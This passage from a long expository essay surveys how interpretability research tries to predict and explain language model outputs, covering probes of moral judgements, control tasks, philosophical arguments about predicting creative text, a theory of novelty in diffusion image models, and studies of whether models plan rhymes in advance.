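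Random sampling also limits how accurate a predictor can be. If a model samples its answers and would answer "wrong" 90% of the time on some dilemma, no predictor can have an expected accuracy above 90% on it. Researchers can estimate this limit by repeating the question, but the rate at which two runs agree is lower than the limit, at 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% in this example. With an open model, they can avoid the problem for one-word answers by predicting the probability of "wrong" instead of a single sampled verdict.

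### Two large probing studies

In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models work through moral cases in four written steps, from identifying the issue to giving a final judgement. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points for each step among five moral frameworks: Kantian deontology, utilitarianism, virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do) and two theories that base morality on agreement between people. The framework with the most points changed between consecutive steps more than half the time.

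Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict these points from the hidden state at the end of each step. They used 350 scenarios for training, 75 for validation and 75 for testing. To score a probe they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the actual ones and grows as they move apart:

divergence = sum over the frameworks of actual share × log(actual share ÷ predicted share)

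Probes on the best layer had a divergence of 0.123 for Llama and 0.137 for Qwen. A baseline that used only the typical mix for each step had 0.159 and 0.165, so the probes reduced the divergence by about 22% and 17%. In Llama, 26 of the 81 layers did almost as well as the best one, so the information was not confined to one layer.

This is a moderate improvement, but it does not meet the standard of prediction. The probes predicted the mix of frameworks in a step rather than the verdict, and they did so after the model had written that step. GPT-OSS-120B had also assigned the points by reading the text alone, so a good enough text classifier could match the labels without access to the hidden states. To meet the standard, a study would have to predict the final verdict from the hidden states at the end of the prompt, and test the predictor on scenarios from a source not used to train it.

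Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, asked how well hidden states reflect human moral categories. They used 251,334 crowd-sourced judgements to describe each action by ten numbers, one each for care, harm, fairness, cheating and six similar categories. Most were zero, and the rest recorded how typical the action was of that category. For example, a killing is a more typical case of harm than a slap. They then extracted hidden states for 16,135 actions from 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and trained a linear probe on each layer to predict all ten numbers.

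The measure was R², the share of the variation in the numbers that a probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. The best result for any model was 0.26, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Care and harm were the easiest to recover, with an R² of 0.34 in the same model. Recovering how typical an action is of each category is much harder than telling moral sentences from matched neutral ones, which Reblitz-Richardson's probes did with perfect accuracy. Each judgement Li and colleagues used came from a single annotator, so some of the unexplained variation must be disagreement between people that no probe could predict.

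The models' verdicts may still be predictable despite the low R². Li and colleagues trained four of the models to prefer answers that matched the human judgements. The models' accuracy on those judgements rose quickly to between 69% and 78%, while the similarity between their hidden states and the ten human categories hardly changed. A researcher who looked only for those categories would have missed whatever produced the new verdicts.

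### Objections to the standard

One objection is that it is easy to predict accurately within a single dataset. For example, besides the probe for human labels, Shi trained one to tell whether a question was about a rule ("Given the social rule that...") or about consequences ("Considering the outcomes..."). It was 100% accurate on the benchmark's test questions, but so were two classifiers that only counted words and word pairs. Shi then wrote 32 questions with new phrasings. The word-count classifiers fell to 50% and 44%, and the probe fell to 59% (19 of 32), which is compatible with guessing. A hand-written list of keywords scored 75%.

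The objection is right about many published accuracies, but it is a reason to use harder tests rather than give up on prediction. Even a test on another dataset may be too easy. When Shi held out each of the four sources of moral cases in turn, the probe reached at least 90% on three and 52% on the fourth. The sources shared question templates, and the fourth was the only one whose two kinds of question began with the same words.

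A more serious objection is that a probe may succeed without telling us anything about how the model works. This can happen in two ways. The first is that the probe learns the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. They trained probes to read the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Only a probe that memorised the tags could do well. They defined

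selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network's control score showed how much it could learn by memorising.

Control tasks need some adjustment for moral verdicts. Words recur across sentences, but each dilemma usually appears only once, so training on a random label for each dilemma would not help a probe on the test set. The labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as the moral rule at stake or the question template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) made a similar adjustment when predicting whether patching a hidden state into another run would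 succeed. One control gave every hidden state at the same position in the reasoning the same random label, to measure how well a probe could do by recognising the position.

The other possibility is that the model makes little use of the information the probe reads, as with the neurons Goel and colleagues removed. Control tasks cannot detect this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence only that the hidden states encode a property. Liga and colleagues tested whether models use the direction associated with moral words by removing it from one layer. In seven of the eight models, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2% to 11%. Shi removed the directions for the type of question and for the human label, and found almost no selective effect.

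Testing a probe on new cases can sometimes reveal that it predicts a model's verdicts from information the model does not use. Suppose a model represents whether a story involves a child but does not use this in its verdicts, and most of the training stories with children describe cruelty. A probe could learn to predict "wrong" whenever a child appears, and it would then fail on new stories where children receive help. But if children and cruelty also went together in the new stories, the probe would still succeed, and only an intervention on the hidden states could reveal the mistake.

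### Using a black box to set the ceiling

A further objection is that the best predictor of a model is the model itself. A researcher can predict the model's verdict on a new case by running a copy of it, but this explains no more than a complete record of the network's arithmetic would.

This shows that prediction is not sufficient, but a predictor that explains nothing can still be useful. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used one to improve a simple model of human moral choice. The data were about 15 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars in which people chose between two groups of pedestrians.

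Their simple model gave each side of the road a value. It added up the weights of the characters on that side, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and adjusted the total if saving that side required the car to swerve or if the pedestrians were crossing illegally. The larger the difference between the two values, the higher the probability it assigned to saving the side with the higher value. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a neural network on the same information, without specifying how to combine the characters. The network was hard to interpret but more accurate, so people's choices had to contain patterns that the simple model had missed.

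The obvious way to find them is to look at the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions are furthest from the data. With many dilemmas, however, the largest errors are often noise:

average squared error against the data = average squared error against the true pattern + variance of the noise

In the dilemma with the largest error, 99.4% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% had done so. The network predicted 17% and the simple model 12%, so the 99.4% figure was probably an error in the data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network rather than with the data. They call this method Scientific Regret Minimization, because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

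The largest differences between the simple model and the network involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. Most people saved the person. The simple model often predicted the opposite, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a principle that people come before animals, fitted the model again and looked for the next group of errors. After four rounds, the readable model was as accurate as the network:

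| Model of people's choices | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Both combined | 75.6% |
| Combined model after four rounds of improvement | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Predicting from people's actual choices on each dilemma | 80.4% |

The limit in the last row is somewhat too high, because it uses the same data for prediction and testing. The gain from 75.6% to 76.8% is small, but it came with new, testable claims about moral judgement. One was that the general preference for humans over animals does not fully extend to criminals. In a preregistered experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals at rates 11% to 28% lower than those for other people.

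The same method could work for a language model. In the worked example, always predicting "wrong" reaches 80% accuracy and the probe reaches 86%, which shows that an improvement of six percentage points is possible. If a readable model using only need, harm and ownership reached 84% on the same new dilemmas, it would achieve four of those six points. Researchers could then look for a missing consideration in the dilemmas that the probe gets right and the readable model gets wrong. Noise is less of an obstacle with language models than with people, because researchers can repeat a question as often as they like.

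Scientific Regret Minimization finds a rule that predicts choices, but it doesn't identify the process that produces them. A language model could behave as if it weighed need against ownership without having a separate part for each. To turn the rule into a mechanistic explanation, researchers would have to find the part of the network that corresponds to each term and show that changing that part changes the verdict as the rule predicts.

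## Whether creative text can be predicted at all

Nobody thinks worse of a moral verdict because they saw it coming. Creative writing seems different. Boden's definition requires creative ideas to be surprising, as well as new and valuable, and this suggests an argument that prediction is the wrong standard for it:

1. A creative text is surprising.
2. A text that somebody has predicted from an explanation is not surprising.
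3. Therefore, if somebody can use an explanation of a model to predict one of its texts, that text is not creative.
4. Therefore, no explanation of creative writing can succeed by predicting it.

If the argument is sound, every successful prediction would show that the researcher had explained something other than creativity.

### Surprising to whom

The argument leaves open who has to be surprised. In *Precis of The creative mind*, Boden (1994) imagines a parent whose daughter is struggling with a principle in her physics homework. The parent leaves a gadget that works by this principle on the kitchen table, expecting her to play with it and see the connection. If she does, the idea surprises her but not her parent.

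In Boden's terms, the idea is new to the daughter but not new in history. Similarly, a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* might compare sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Boden says in *Creativity in a Nutshell* that her remark is imaginative even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

Predicting an idea that is new in history is more puzzling, because anyone who predicts it in full has already formulated it. But this affects only who had the idea first. *Creativity* (2023), Paul and Stokes's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses Newton's calculus, which was creative even if Leibniz had invented calculus earlier, because Newton did not copy it. Similarly, a model's line of verse is no less original because a researcher privately predicted it. For a language model, "new to its maker" could mean that the line was in neither the training data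 nor the prompt. A prediction doesn't change that, and it doesn't make the line less surprising to readers who haven't seen the prediction.

An unpredictable text is not necessarily creative. Boden's example is a sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top, three miles from some artificial flowers. Probably nobody had thought of it before, but she denies that it is creative in her sense, because any competent speaker could produce it using the ordinary rules of English.

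### Whether creativity has causes

A defender of the argument could insist that real creativity must surprise everyone, even someone who knows all its causes. The philosopher Carl Hausman held a similar view. Kronfeldner (2017), in *Explaining creativity*, quotes him as requiring that genuine novelty be "unpredicted" and disconnected from the past. On this view, nothing with a full causal explanation is truly creative.

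On this view, a language model can be creative only in the random choice of each token, if at all, because the weights and the prompt determine the token probabilities. But replacing a computer's random number generator with a truly random physical source would hardly make an uncreative model creative.

Kronfeldner replies that Hausman confuses creativity with freedom from all causes. His view implies that nobody is creative if human beings are part of nature and lack such freedom, and that everybody is equally creative, even when casting a vote, if they have it. She argues that creativity requires independence only from particular causes. An original idea is partly independent of any model its maker might have copied, and a spontaneous idea is partly independent of what its maker already knew. Her example is the chemist August Kekulé, who reported finding the ring structure of benzene after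 dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Even if a visit to a zoo had caused the dream, the idea would still have been creative, because snakes have nothing to do with benzene.

The philosopher Berys Gaut also requires spontaneity. As Paul and Stokes describe his view, people who act creatively cannot start with an exact plan of both what they will make and how. This condition concerns the maker's knowledge, not an observer's. Researchers could look for such a plan in a language model's hidden states. If those states fixed a whole poem before the first word, that would be some reason to doubt that the writing was spontaneous. Fixing only a rhyme word would be a much weaker reason, because spontaneity comes in degrees.

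Boden thinks researchers will never be able to predict creative work in detail, because people's experiences differ too much. She compares the mind to the weather, which is hard to forecast even if it is fully deterministic. Paul and Stokes say that psychologists make progress by identifying some of the causes of creativity, without expecting to predict its results perfectly. But Boden also says that a writer's style can be quite predictable. Samuel Johnson complained that only John Donne would have compared a good man to a telescope. A reader who knew Donne's work might have predicted a far-fetched comparison without predicting the telescope.

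### Four targets of prediction

The example of Donne shows that it matters what a researcher is trying to predict. There are at least four possible targets:

| Target | Example for the second line of a couplet | How to score the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The exact text | Write out the line word for word | Check whether it matches |
| The probability distribution over texts | Give the probability of every possible line | Compare these with the model's probabilities |
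| A chosen property of the text | Name the theme, the metre or the last word | Check whether the line has the property |
| Readers' judgements | Say how original readers will find the line | Compare with their ratings |

The argument from surprise is most plausible when applied to a text's exact wording. Someone who correctly predicts that a poem will be about grief may still find every line surprising.

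Some properties of creative text can be predicted from the prompt alone. If the prompt asks for a sonnet, anyone can predict fourteen lines without looking inside the model. An explanation should get credit only for predicting properties that the prompt doesn't specify, just as a probe for moral verdicts has to be more accurate than a classifier given only the text.

Predicting how readers will judge a model's writing requires knowledge of the readers as well as the model. Judges often disagree about creativity, and Boden points out that what people count as valuable depends partly on their culture and its history. A researcher could therefore understand a model completely and still not know whether people will like its poems.

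### What a perfect explanation could predict

Suppose a model writes a passage of 200 tokens, with an average uncertainty of 1.5 bits per token. This is the same uncertainty as choosing between about 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step, since 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8. The total uncertainty is 200 × 1.5 = 300 bits, so

probability of a typical passage ≈ 2^−300 ≈ 5 × 10^−91

Even a researcher with a perfect explanation of the model would almost never predict the exact passage it would write. The best guess would be the most probable passage, but if the most likely token had a probability of 60% at every step, a 200-token passage made up of those tokens would have a probability of only 0.6^200, or about 4 × 10^−45. It would also be an unusual passage, because in a typical one about 80 of the 200 tokens would not be the most likely choice.

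The same researcher could state the probability distribution exactly, including how surprising the passage will be on average (300 bits), without knowing what the text will be. So the argument from surprise fails even for the person making the prediction, who can be completely right about the distribution and still be surprised by the text.

Researchers can score an imperfect explanation by how many extra bits it needs. Suppose its predicted probabilities imply an average of 1.7 bits per token on the model's own passages, compared with 1.5 for the model itself. The difference of 0.2 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Huang and colleagues used for moral frameworks. Over 200 tokens it adds up to 40 bits, so the explanation typically makes a passage about a trillion times less probable than the model does, even though the error per token is small. Whether that error is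 small enough to be impressive depends on the baseline, because another language model trained on similar text might also come close without explaining anything.

### What the random seed changes

A separate program picks a token from the model's probabilities by drawing a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that after "and hoped that dawn would end the", the model gives "night" a probability of 70%, "fight" 20% and all other tokens combined 10%. The program might choose "night" if the number is below 0.7 and "fight" if it is between 0.7 and 0.9. The numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a value called the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers.

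Someone who knows the seed can therefore reproduce the exact text by running a copy of the model with the same settings, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding. Predicting the text from an explanation is much harder. If the number drawn is 0.75, the model writes "fight", but a researcher whose explanation gives "night" a probability of 76% will predict "night". Even if the explanation led to the right token 99% of the time, all 200 tokens would be right only about 13% of the time (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). After the first mistake, the rest of the predicted text can differ greatly from the real text.

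Knowing the random seed removes chance but does not help anyone understand the model. The seed is like the zoo visit in Kekulé's case, a cause that has nothing to do with the subject. Boden argues that such accidents contribute to creativity only if the maker can fit them into the work. She describes a jazz drummer with Tourette's syndrome whose tics produced unexpected sounds, which he built into his improvisations. A researcher could force an unlikely word into the middle of a line and predict how the language model will continue. This would test an explanation of how the model uses accidents without requiring anyone to predict the accidents.

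### A theory that predicts new images

For images, there is a theory that predicts individual new outputs. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, studied networks that learn to remove noise from pictures. Such a network generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. In the version they used, the only randomness is in the initial noise, so that noise plays the same role as a seed.

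It is puzzling that these networks produce anything new. The ideal solution to their training task is known exactly. Leaving out some scaling factors, it moves the noisy image at each step as follows:

change in the image = sum over training images of weight × (training image − noisy image)

Each training image's weight is the probability that the noisy image is a noisy version of it. As the noisy image moves towards one training image, that training image's weight increases, which pulls the noisy image closer until it becomes an exact copy. A network that learned its task perfectly would therefore only reproduce its training data.

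Kamb and Ganguli identified two constraints that prevent this in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. One is locality: the change to a pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The other is equivariance: shifting the input shifts the output in the same way, so the network treats a patch identically wherever it occurs. They then worked out the best possible solution under both constraints. It has the same form as the ideal one, but each pixel has its own set of weights, and the sum runs over small patches from anywhere in any training image:

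change in a pixel = sum over training patches of weight × (central pixel of the patch − current pixel)

Different parts of the picture can now move towards different training images. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a patch mosaic. They proved that, if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the central pixel of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 × 3 pixels. The mosaics are all the black and white pictures in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 block around it, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the image.

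With equivariance alone, the solution could only produce shifted copies of the training images, and with locality alone, it could mix patches from different images but only in their original positions. In practice, most networks add a border of zeros around the image, which gives pixels near the edge some information about their position, and the theory allows for this.

Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory on two types of network and four sets of small images: handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and animals, and faces. They gave the theory and the network the same initial noise and compared the resulting images using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. The median r² was about 0.95 for the best-predicted network on each dataset, and as low as 0.89 for some other combinations of network and dataset. The theory was not entirely independent of the networks, because Kamb and Ganguli measured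 how the patch size shrinks during generation and set the theory's patch size to match. They also found that, for one type of network, the theory fitted faces better without equivariance. But neither adjustment contains information about an individual image.

The theory predicts some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Towards the end of the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the image can turn into a leg without any information about how many legs are elsewhere.

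This shows that some novel work can be predicted. The images were far from anything in the training data, and the theory predicted them individually, but it needed the initial noise to do so. Without the noise, it would give a distribution over images, as in the example of the 200-token passage.

It is less clear how much the theory explains. A trained network has no access to its training images while it generates, so it cannot literally carry out this sum over patches. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, the results support behavioural faithfulness but not explanatory faithfulness. Kamb and Ganguli derived the theory from the networks' design rather than by studying their internal parts.

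The predictions are also less accurate for networks with attention, which can connect distant parts of an image. For one such network, trained on the objects and animals, the median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal solution that only memorises. The network often seemed to turn the theory's mosaic into a recognisable object, for example by separating the object from the background, and the theory does not explain how.

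Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026), in *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, compared several theories with another network with attention on the same dataset:

| Source of the predicted image | r² |
|---|---|
| Ideal solution that only memorises | −0.14 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's theory | 0.66 |
| Wiener filter (a classical linear method) | 0.72 |
| Niedoba and colleagues' best theory | 0.76 |
| A second trained network | 0.93 |

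The memorising solution scored far lower here than in Kamb and Ganguli's test, so the figures from the two papers are not directly comparable. Even so, the Wiener filter beat the patch mosaic using only the average image and the correlations between pixels, with no account of how patches combine. A high r² may therefore largely reflect correct predictions of the broad areas of light and colour. The second network's score shows that most of what the theories miss is not noise. Niedoba and colleagues also cite evidence that networks trained on separate halves of a dataset can produce nearly identical images from the same noise, so much of what is new in an image does not depend on chance details of training.

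Kamb and Ganguli's theory does not cover value or meaning. It treats a third trouser leg just like a well-placed sleeve, because both are consistent with the surrounding patches. Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, found that small changes to a popular type of network led to very different kinds of new images, many of them highly unrealistic. They conclude that these models succeed only when the constraints built into the network suit the kind of images it is meant to produce. Explaining novelty therefore does not yet explain creativity in Boden's sense.

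### Why text is harder

As of late 2026, there seems to be no comparable theory for text. One likely reason is that language models depend on attention, and the theory of images is less accurate for models that use it. The last word of a couplet has to rhyme with the last word of the line before, and a story may depend on a detail from many pages back. A mosaic of short phrases, each consistent with its neighbours, would miss these longer-range connections.

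The theory is also hard to apply to text because it starts from an ideal solution that is defined for every noisy image. For a model that writes one token at a time, the obvious equivalent would be to count which tokens followed the same opening in the training data, but this doesn't work for an opening that never appeared there. A theory would need a way to decide which earlier texts are similar, and similarity between texts depends heavily on meaning. Errors are also harder to measure in text, because replacing "now" with "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a slightly wrong pixel barely changes a picture.

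Diffusion models for text replace some tokens with random ones and learn to restore the originals. Pham, Zaki and colleagues (2026), in *Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data*, write that the workings of these models "remain poorly investigated". They trained such models on different amounts of data. With little data, a model could restore damaged sentences from its training set but changed the words of sentences it had not seen. With more data, it became worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until it did equally well on both. The model's uncertainty about each token helps to show which stage it has reached, because this uncertainty almost disappears when a model is memorising. Researchers can use these findings to predict when a model will start to write new sentences, but not which sentences it will write.

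The closest equivalent in text to the three-legged trousers is in *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on how networks learn to combine parts into wholes. It predicts that diffusion models trained on limited data will produce text that is coherent over short stretches but not as a whole, and that these stretches will get longer with more training. Experiments on a large collection of web text confirmed this. The prediction concerns a property of the text rather than its exact wording, and such a property is also a more realistic target for language models that write one token at a time. To predict something about an individual poem, researchers need a property that the prompt leaves open and anyone can check, such as which of several possible rhymes will end the line.

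## Rhyme planning as a test of prediction and control

A program can check whether a couplet rhymes by looking up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary, even though the writer is free to choose the rest of the second line. Dictionaries lack some words, and strict matching rejects near-rhymes such as "craze" and "page". But the check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the poem, which helps explain why the couplet is the best-studied case of creative writing in mechanistic interpretability.

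A model could produce a rhyme by improvising, which means choosing a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or by planning, which means choosing the last word early and writing the words before it to fit. Both methods can produce the same line, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

### The rabbit and the habit

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. They studied its hidden states with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but is trained to approximate the feed-forward blocks using a small number of active features.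 Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so both the ending and the words leading up to it changed. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for a planned word from another poem, such as "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. When they varied the position of the intervention in the carrot couplet, it had an effect only at the line break.

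This explanation did well on both prediction and control, but only for a few poems. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some features or the model does not always plan. Nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment, because the model's weights are not public.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. A model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", which may cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so this is forward planning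 only. Suppressing the representation of "rabbit" in Haiku changed the preceding words from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which is evidence of backward planning.

Forward planning alone is a weak condition for rhymes, because the sound of "fright" must influence the end of the next line in any model that rhymes, including one that improvises. In one test, *Where's the Plan?* replaced the hidden state for "fright" with the one for "fear" in an early layer, and the model completed the couplet with "and hoped that someone would appear." This is almost the same as editing the prompt, and an improvising model would respond in the same way. An intervention at the line break is more informative because a line break has no sound of its own to rhyme with.

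### Tests on open models

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning by two criteria that a feature must meet. First, a future word must be among the words whose probability the feature raises most. Second, subtracting the feature must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the future word, and remove the future word from the output. A feature that meets the first criterion but has an effect only immediately before the word counts as improvisation.

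Given the carrot line, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with about two billion parameters, wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features met both criteria at any point in the line. The features that raised the probability of "habit" did so only at the last step, where features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The same procedure can detect planning in this model, since it did so in 13 of 60 programming tasks. However, the result for poetry rests mainly on one couplet, and the first criterion might miss a plan that specified a sound rather than a word.

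*What's the plan?* covers far more poems and models, with steering experiments on 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers made each steering vector from 85 first lines in each of two rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ow", and added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. Steering at the last word worked in every model, and most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

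To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. For example, they checked whether a model given "And stood for years, enduring every" would still produce "trick" when it no longer had to rhyme with "brick". All the models produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance. Results were similar for steered and unsteered lines, so steering seems to have changed more than the last word. For example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

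However, a model could score above chance on this test without planning. If it improvised but tended to end the line as soon as a rhyming word happened to fit, its lines would also lead naturally to their last words.

Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning differently, in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and added those for another sound. In the larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. Next, they removed the last word from both the steered and the original second lines and had the model complete each one while still steering towards the new rhyme. The model was as likely to produce that rhyme after the original words as after the steered ones, so steering had done little to make the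 earlier words lead up to it.

Hanna and Ameisen's analysis of the features suggests how the models rhyme without a plan. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching end cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound from there. Some circuits in the 14B model also contained features for a particular upcoming word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen used such features to steer ordinary stories, larger models more often built a suitable phrase around the word, but few outputs included the word while also staying coherent and adapting the context.

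The ability to plan over a shorter distance increased more clearly with model size. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the 14B model usually chose "an" where it was needed. Features for the upcoming noun were active before the article was written, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely.

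### Information that is present but unused

*Where's the Plan?* compares what researchers can decode at the line break with what the model uses there. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, probes at the line break were clearly more accurate than probes at the first token of the new line. This advantage tended to grow with model size, rising in Gemma 3 from 11 percentage points at 1B parameters to 38 at 27B.

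The researchers then copied hidden states from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table shows how often the second line took on the new rhyme when they replaced the hidden states in all layers at one position:

| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

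Only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break. Copying one layer at a time showed that the last word controlled the rhyme until around layer 30, after which the line break did, with a peak of 63% at layer 33.

The researchers replaced the hidden state at the last word and recorded what each attention head then passed to the line break, to find which heads carry the rhyme between the two positions. They then inserted the recorded outputs of selected heads into an otherwise normal run. Inserting the outputs of five heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the 63% peak, while random sets of heads had no effect. In a simpler version of the test, patching any single head had no measurable effect and patching the top three had almost none, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the mechanism. These figures all come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% interval for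 the peak runs from 48% to 78%.

In Llama and Qwen, the line break contains information about the coming rhyme that seems to play no part in producing it. The line break may pick up this information because its attention heads attend to the preceding word. An explanation that attributes Llama's rhymes to a plan at the line break could predict the last word accurately and still fail, because it falsely implies that changing the hidden state there will change the rhyme. Only an intervention can reveal this error, as with the probe that predicted moral verdicts from the presence of a child.

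Information that is unused in a normal run might still serve as a backup. *What's the plan?* blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the last word, the line break or both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. The same experiment on Llama would show whether its line break can serve as a backup for the last word.

### A replication that found a different mechanism

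Interventions are easy to misread, as one researcher's correction of his own result shows. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported that the Haiku finding held in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma, suppressing one rhyme and injecting the word "around" worked at only one position, where it raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. But that position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin acknowledged that the line break had no effect on the rhyme in these models.

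In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), Jacopin then ended the prompt at the line break, so the model had to write the whole line. Injecting "around" at the line break made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines, as in "Around the beach he soon found out," but did not change the rhyme. Among lines that did not contain the injected word, the number ending in its rhyme family fell from 17 to 0. Across all lines, the number rose from 21 to 38, which could be mistaken for modest success.

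These experiments used features that directly promote a word, which may be the wrong features for changing a plan. Jacopin therefore also replaced the entire hidden state at the line break, in every layer, with the state from a poem that differed only in the word setting the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, the new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention, a difference that chance could explain. The copied and original states differed measurably, so the line break again encoded something about the previous word that had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

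Some evidence suggests that a newer Claude model does use the line break. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description. At the line break of the carrot couplet, the description for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, reconstructed hidden states from both versions, and steered the model with the difference between them. One resulting line was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

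Steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd. The descriptions can also include false details, so the intervention is better evidence than the descriptions. The couplet was well known by 2026, so Opus 4.6 may have remembered the line, in which case "rabbit" at the line break would reflect memory rather than planning.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

*What's the plan?* concludes that implicit planning is universal in models from 1B parameters upwards, whereas *Where's the Plan?* finds an active planning site at the line break in one of 14 models. Yet their measurements largely agree that intervening on the last word works in most models, and that the line break matters in Gemma 3 27B but hardly at all in Qwen3 or Llama. They disagree about which position counts as evidence of planning. An improvising model would also respond to a change at the last word, so success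 there doesn't establish the kind of planning that made the Haiku result interesting.

The disagreement about backward planning in Qwen3 comes from how the researchers measured it. With the first line removed, the words of the second line still favoured the right rhyme. When the first line was present, the words produced under steering gave no advantage. In the first test, a well-timed ending can look like a plan. A weak plan can go undetected in the second, because steering may push the model to the rhyme whatever words come before it. Together, the results suggest that these models have at most a slight tendency to prepare for the rhyme.

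Some of the differences come from the models themselves. The same patching method gave 67% in Gemma 3 27B and 2% in Llama 3.1 70B, so size alone does not determine whether a model uses the line break. Gemma 2 2B and Haiku also appear to differ, and missing features cannot easily explain this, because copying the whole hidden state does not require features. It is unclear which aspect of Gemma 3 27B's design or training causes the difference.

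### How much of a poem the rhyme covers

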